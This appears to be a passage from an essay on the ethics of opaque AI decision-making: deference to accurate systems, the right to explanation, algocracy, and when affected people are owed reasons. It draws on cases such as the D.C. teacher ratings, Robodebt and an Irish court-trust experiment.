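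Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the track-record argument, but resists its full conclusion that users should replace their own reasons with the machine's verdict. Because the machine has a good record, users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. It doesn't hesitate or contradict itself as a struggling expert might, so they may not notice when it goes wrong. And a doctor who stops reasoning about a case and gets no reasons from the machine has no way to judge its answer.

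Lange therefore wants people to treat the machine's answer as strong evidence to weigh with their own. Once the machine has proved itself, they should accept its view by default, but reconsider if:

- the question falls outside the field in which people have tested the machine;
- there is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same mistake;
- a person or another machine of similar reliability disagrees;
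- they have a reason of their own that the machine probably didn't consider.

People could invoke the last exception so often that the rule would have little effect. Clinicians used this "broken leg" argument for decades to justify overruling formulas, usually without improving on them. Lange answers that users can give the machine the missing information and ask again, or weigh the information themselves. Asking again is safer because it leaves less room for wishful thinking, but a program that reads only scans can't take account of a patient's history.

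Lange thinks few current systems deserve this default. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, regular reliability checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow programs for reading medical images come close if they have been through rigorous clinical tests.

This rule is about what to believe, which may not determine what to do. Even a doctor who fully accepts a warning from REDMOD should believe that the patient probably doesn't have cancer, since most of its warnings would be false alarms. Some patients would want an endoscopy at those odds, and others would rather wait. Greater accuracy would change the odds, but the doctor would still need to know how much a particular patient minds the procedure.

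### Being able to plan and to object

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model to identify poor teachers and used its ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and its owner kept the details private. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify a measure it could not explain.

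*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses this case to argue that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to know an institution's rules to influence them, plan around them and challenge mistaken or unfair decisions. The interest is strongest where an institution has power over people's prospects and they can't realistically avoid it, as with courts, welfare offices, employers and lenders.

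A perfectly accurate model would not satisfy this interest. Even if the ratings had been right about every teacher in Washington, a low-rated teacher still wouldn't have known what to improve before the next rating. Accuracy would remove the need to correct mistakes only if it were perfect and everyone could be sure of that.

Vredenburgh considers the objection that a right to an explanation would be either useless or too expensive. Most people would not understand a full explanation of a complex model, a simple one might be false, and one tailored to each applicant could cost more than the institution can afford. She replies that institutions need only describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the description. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to give this help. After the state automated its decisions about who qualified, it sent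 people notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate", and they had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

Vredenburgh also points to Robodebt, where campaigners publicised the general method and people could then correct their debts without a detailed account of their own case. But that method was a single division, whereas a simplified description of a neural network might be right about most applicants and wrong about the one who is appealing. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may defeat any simple description. She would rule out such a system when the stakes are high, it harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, and it leaves them unable to learn how to comply with the rules. She is more willing to accept rough explanations when an institution is distributing benefits.

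Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide explanations that serve these purposes, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. This would work well for some complaints. For example, an auditor could find that a lender's program rejects too many reliable borrowers from one district without knowing how the program works. But the audit wouldn't tell a rejected borrower what to do before applying again.

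### Power that nobody can follow

Amazon has stocked some of its warehouses by putting each item wherever there is room. Workers need an algorithm to tell them where to go, because no human could keep track of where everything is. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) fears that government could come to depend on algorithms in the same way. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit the part that people play in decisions.

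Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens the state's right to coerce its citizens. He doesn't think good results alone can make up for this. If they could, a court would be justified in treating witnesses cruelly whenever that led to more accurate verdicts.

Danaher argues that a state which respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and criticise the facts behind a decision before it uses force against them. On his view, taxpayers need more than a rough understanding that a program selects likely tax evaders; they must also know which facts it uses. He accepts that citizens already depend on experts they can't follow, but he sees this as a compromise that societies should try to outgrow, and he thinks algorithms that rely on large amounts of data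 could widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* contains a more serious objection, that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. On this view, there might be little wrong with an opaque program that chose whom to audit, if inspectors had to prove every debt with documents that the taxpayer could dispute. Danaher could answer that being chosen for an audit is already a burden, and that citizens should be able to find out why they were chosen. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI took a similar position, since it didn't need to find that the system had wrongly accused anyone.

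Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling these systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He also doubts that human review would restore legitimacy, because reviewers may not understand the system either, and if they do, everyone else has to trust the reviewers. He thinks people have a good reason to refuse such systems, but fears they will adopt them anyway for their speed and accuracy and gradually lose the ability to follow how they are governed.

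### Explaining the decision instead of the machine

Buijsman agrees that people need reasons when a decision seriously affects them. But he thinks they need reasons for the decision, and an institution can sometimes give those without explaining the machine. He describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays claims that score highly enough, which leaves those customers with nothing to contest. An employee examines the rest without seeing any advice from the AI, so anyone whose claim fails can ask a person why.

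Another system helps doctors who suspect sepsis by suggesting possible diagnoses and the tests that would reduce their uncertainty. The doctors then base the diagnosis on tests they understand. REDMOD could work in much the same way, since a doctor would diagnose cancer from the tissue sample, not the score. But the endoscopy carries its own risks, and the score may be the only reason to do it. Buijsman acknowledges a similar problem in breast-cancer screening, where a false alarm can be costly.

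His approach would also reduce accuracy wherever the machine makes better final decisions than people. If the insurer's employees wrongly rejected more claims than the AI would have, customers would get clear reasons for worse decisions. Buijsman would accept some loss of accuracy because he thinks people's ability to be heard and to shape their own lives matters, not just the result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, reaches a similarly qualified view, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

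These arrangements could lead to wider use of opaque machines. An insurer that gives reasons for every refusal may face little resistance when it lets software approve most claims.

### What an explanation did for people who lost in court

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

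| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The explanations made a large difference, although people who received one were still more inclined to appeal than not. The researchers attribute most of the effect to respect, because feeling respected statistically accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. If they are right, people wanted more than evidence of accuracy. But participants who already trusted the process may have been more likely to say it respected them, so we can't tell from this analysis which feeling came first.

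The cases were imaginary, and a person facing eviction or prison might care less about courtesy. The researchers also didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so the explanations may have worked partly by making it seem more reliable. A better experiment would tell some participants that the AI was right 80% of the time and others 99%, and give half of each group an explanation. If the explanation made no difference in the 99% group, people probably want explanations as a sign of accuracy.

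Fewer appeals are also not necessarily good. Vredenburgh wants people to have explanations so that they can challenge mistakes, but a court could use the same explanations to persuade people to accept a ruling they should have appealed.

### Which decisions need reasons?

The people affected by some decisions only need the right result, but in other cases whoever decides also owes them an explanation, however good the machine's record is.

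| Decision | What the people affected need | Is a proven record enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Where a hurricane will land | An accurate forecast in time to leave | Yes |
| Which way an airliner should turn to avoid a collision | To miss the other aircraft | Yes |
| Whether a scan shows signs of cancer | A correct reading | Yes, for the reading |
| Whether to have a risky treatment | The odds, and a choice that reflects what they value | No |
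| Whether to refuse someone a loan or a job | To know what counted against them and what they could change | No |
| Whether to demand money or impose a prison sentence | To see the case against them and dispute it | No |

In the first three cases, everyone involved wants the same thing, and an explanation would mainly help them judge whether the answer is right. So once a machine has done better in practice, it is hard to justify refusing it just because it can't give reasons. In the last two cases, one party has power over another, and the person who loses needs reasons they can act on. The choice of treatment differs from both groups because the patient has to make it, and no record of past accuracy can show what that patient wants.

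Whether a prediction needs to come with reasons can depend on how it is used. Suppose a program estimates how long patients will live after pancreatic surgery. A patient deciding whether to have the operation mainly needs the estimate to be accurate. But if the hospital has too few surgeons and uses the estimate to choose whom to treat, it owes the patients it turns away an explanation of why it chose by expected survival, which facts about them affected the estimate, and how they can correct any that are wrong.
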